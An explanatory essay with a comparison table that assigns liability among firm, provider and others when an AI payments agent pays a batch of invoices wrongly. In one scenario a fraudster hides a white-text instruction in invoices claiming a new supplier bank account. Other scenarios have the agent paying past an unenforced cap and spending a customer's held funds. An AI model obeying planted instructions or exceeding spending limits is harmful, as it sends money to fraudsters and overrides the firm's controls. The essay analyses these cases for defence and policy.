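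| An outsider planted the instruction | Ignore the instruction and ask | The outsider, if anyone can find them; otherwise the provider pays its share | The outsider if possible; otherwise provider and firm | Provider blocks the attack; firm verifies bank details separately | Whether a standard defense would have stopped it |
| The sponsor had left | Stop paying when nobody receives its reports | Nobody, since the firm is the victim | Firm | Firm names a new sponsor; provider adds an automatic pause | The firm could have got the money back |
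| A third party bore the loss | Leave the customer's money alone and ask | The firm pays the customer $11,520 | Provider $6,400, firm $5,120 | Provider and firm, as in the original incident | The customer had no say in the arrangement |

**The software failed to enforce a written cap.** Suppose the owner had entered a $2,000 daily cap on the provider's settings page, and the software saved the number but never enforced it. By setting the cap, the firm did what a careful sponsor should do. It would have lost the first $1,920 even with a working cap, but the provider should repay the other $9,600, fix the cap and warn its other customers. The firm still has to read the morning report and stop the agent before the next night. The agent should have stopped at the cap even though the software didn't enforce it.

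The result would be different if the owner had written the cap only in a standing order and the provider had clearly warned that the model might not follow it. The firm should then bear much more of the loss, because it relied on a limit it knew might fail.

**An outsider planted the instruction.** Suppose a fraudster breaks into the supplier's email account and sends the 24 invoices. The fraudster adds a line of white text, which a person wouldn't notice, to tell the agent that these are separate orders and that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent must not follow this instruction, because the fraudster has no authority over it. The firm should alert its bank and the real supplier as soon as it discovers the fraud.

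The fraudster owes the full $11,520, but the firm may never find them. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that a user's malicious prompt to an AI system can become the main legal cause of the harm, but the developer may still share liability if it negligently made the system easy to exploit. The same reasoning applies to a planted instruction. The provider should bear most of the loss if it left out a defense that similar products normally have, though the firm should bear more if it chose to let the agent accept new bank details from an email. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* suggests verifying such changes through a separate process that the agent doesn't control.

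**The sponsor had left and nobody took over.** Suppose the office manager was the agent's named sponsor and left in November. The firm never chose a successor, and the agent's reports go to a closed mailbox. This time the supplier is still solvent and would have returned the money the next morning if asked, but it goes bankrupt two weeks later, before anyone at the firm notices the payments.

The firm should bear this loss because it would have recovered all the money if it had read the report, although the provider should have built in a cap. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based* (2025) describes "negligent supervision" as failing to reasonably monitor or control one's agents, which fits the firm's mistake. The former office manager owes nothing because they no longer had access to the reports or the power to stop the agent. According to ITPro, Daria Hvizdalova of the software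 company Make says that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be running.

The agent should have stopped making payments and tried another contact when its reports bounced. The provider should build in a pause for this situation. If the provider could see that the reports were bouncing and did nothing, it should also bear some of the loss. But if the supplier had been insolvent from the start, reading the report wouldn't have saved the money, and responsibility should be divided as it was in the original incident.

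**A third party bore the loss.** Suppose the agent paid the 24 invoices with $11,520 that the firm was holding for a customer. The agent should never have used that money for the firm's bills. The customer didn't choose the agent, set its limits or agree to the provider's terms, so the firm should repay the full amount at once. It can then claim $6,400 from the provider. If its contract with the provider reduces or rules out that claim, the firm has to absorb the difference.

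The choice of scheme matters most if the firm can't pay. Joint liability would let the customer claim the $11,520 from the provider, while a sponsor-first rule could leave the customer with nothing. Under existing negligence law, the provider might argue that it owed no duty to a customer it had never heard of, or that the loss was purely financial. Whatever happens to the claim, the provider should add the missing cap immediately, because its other customers' agents could make the same mistake the next night.
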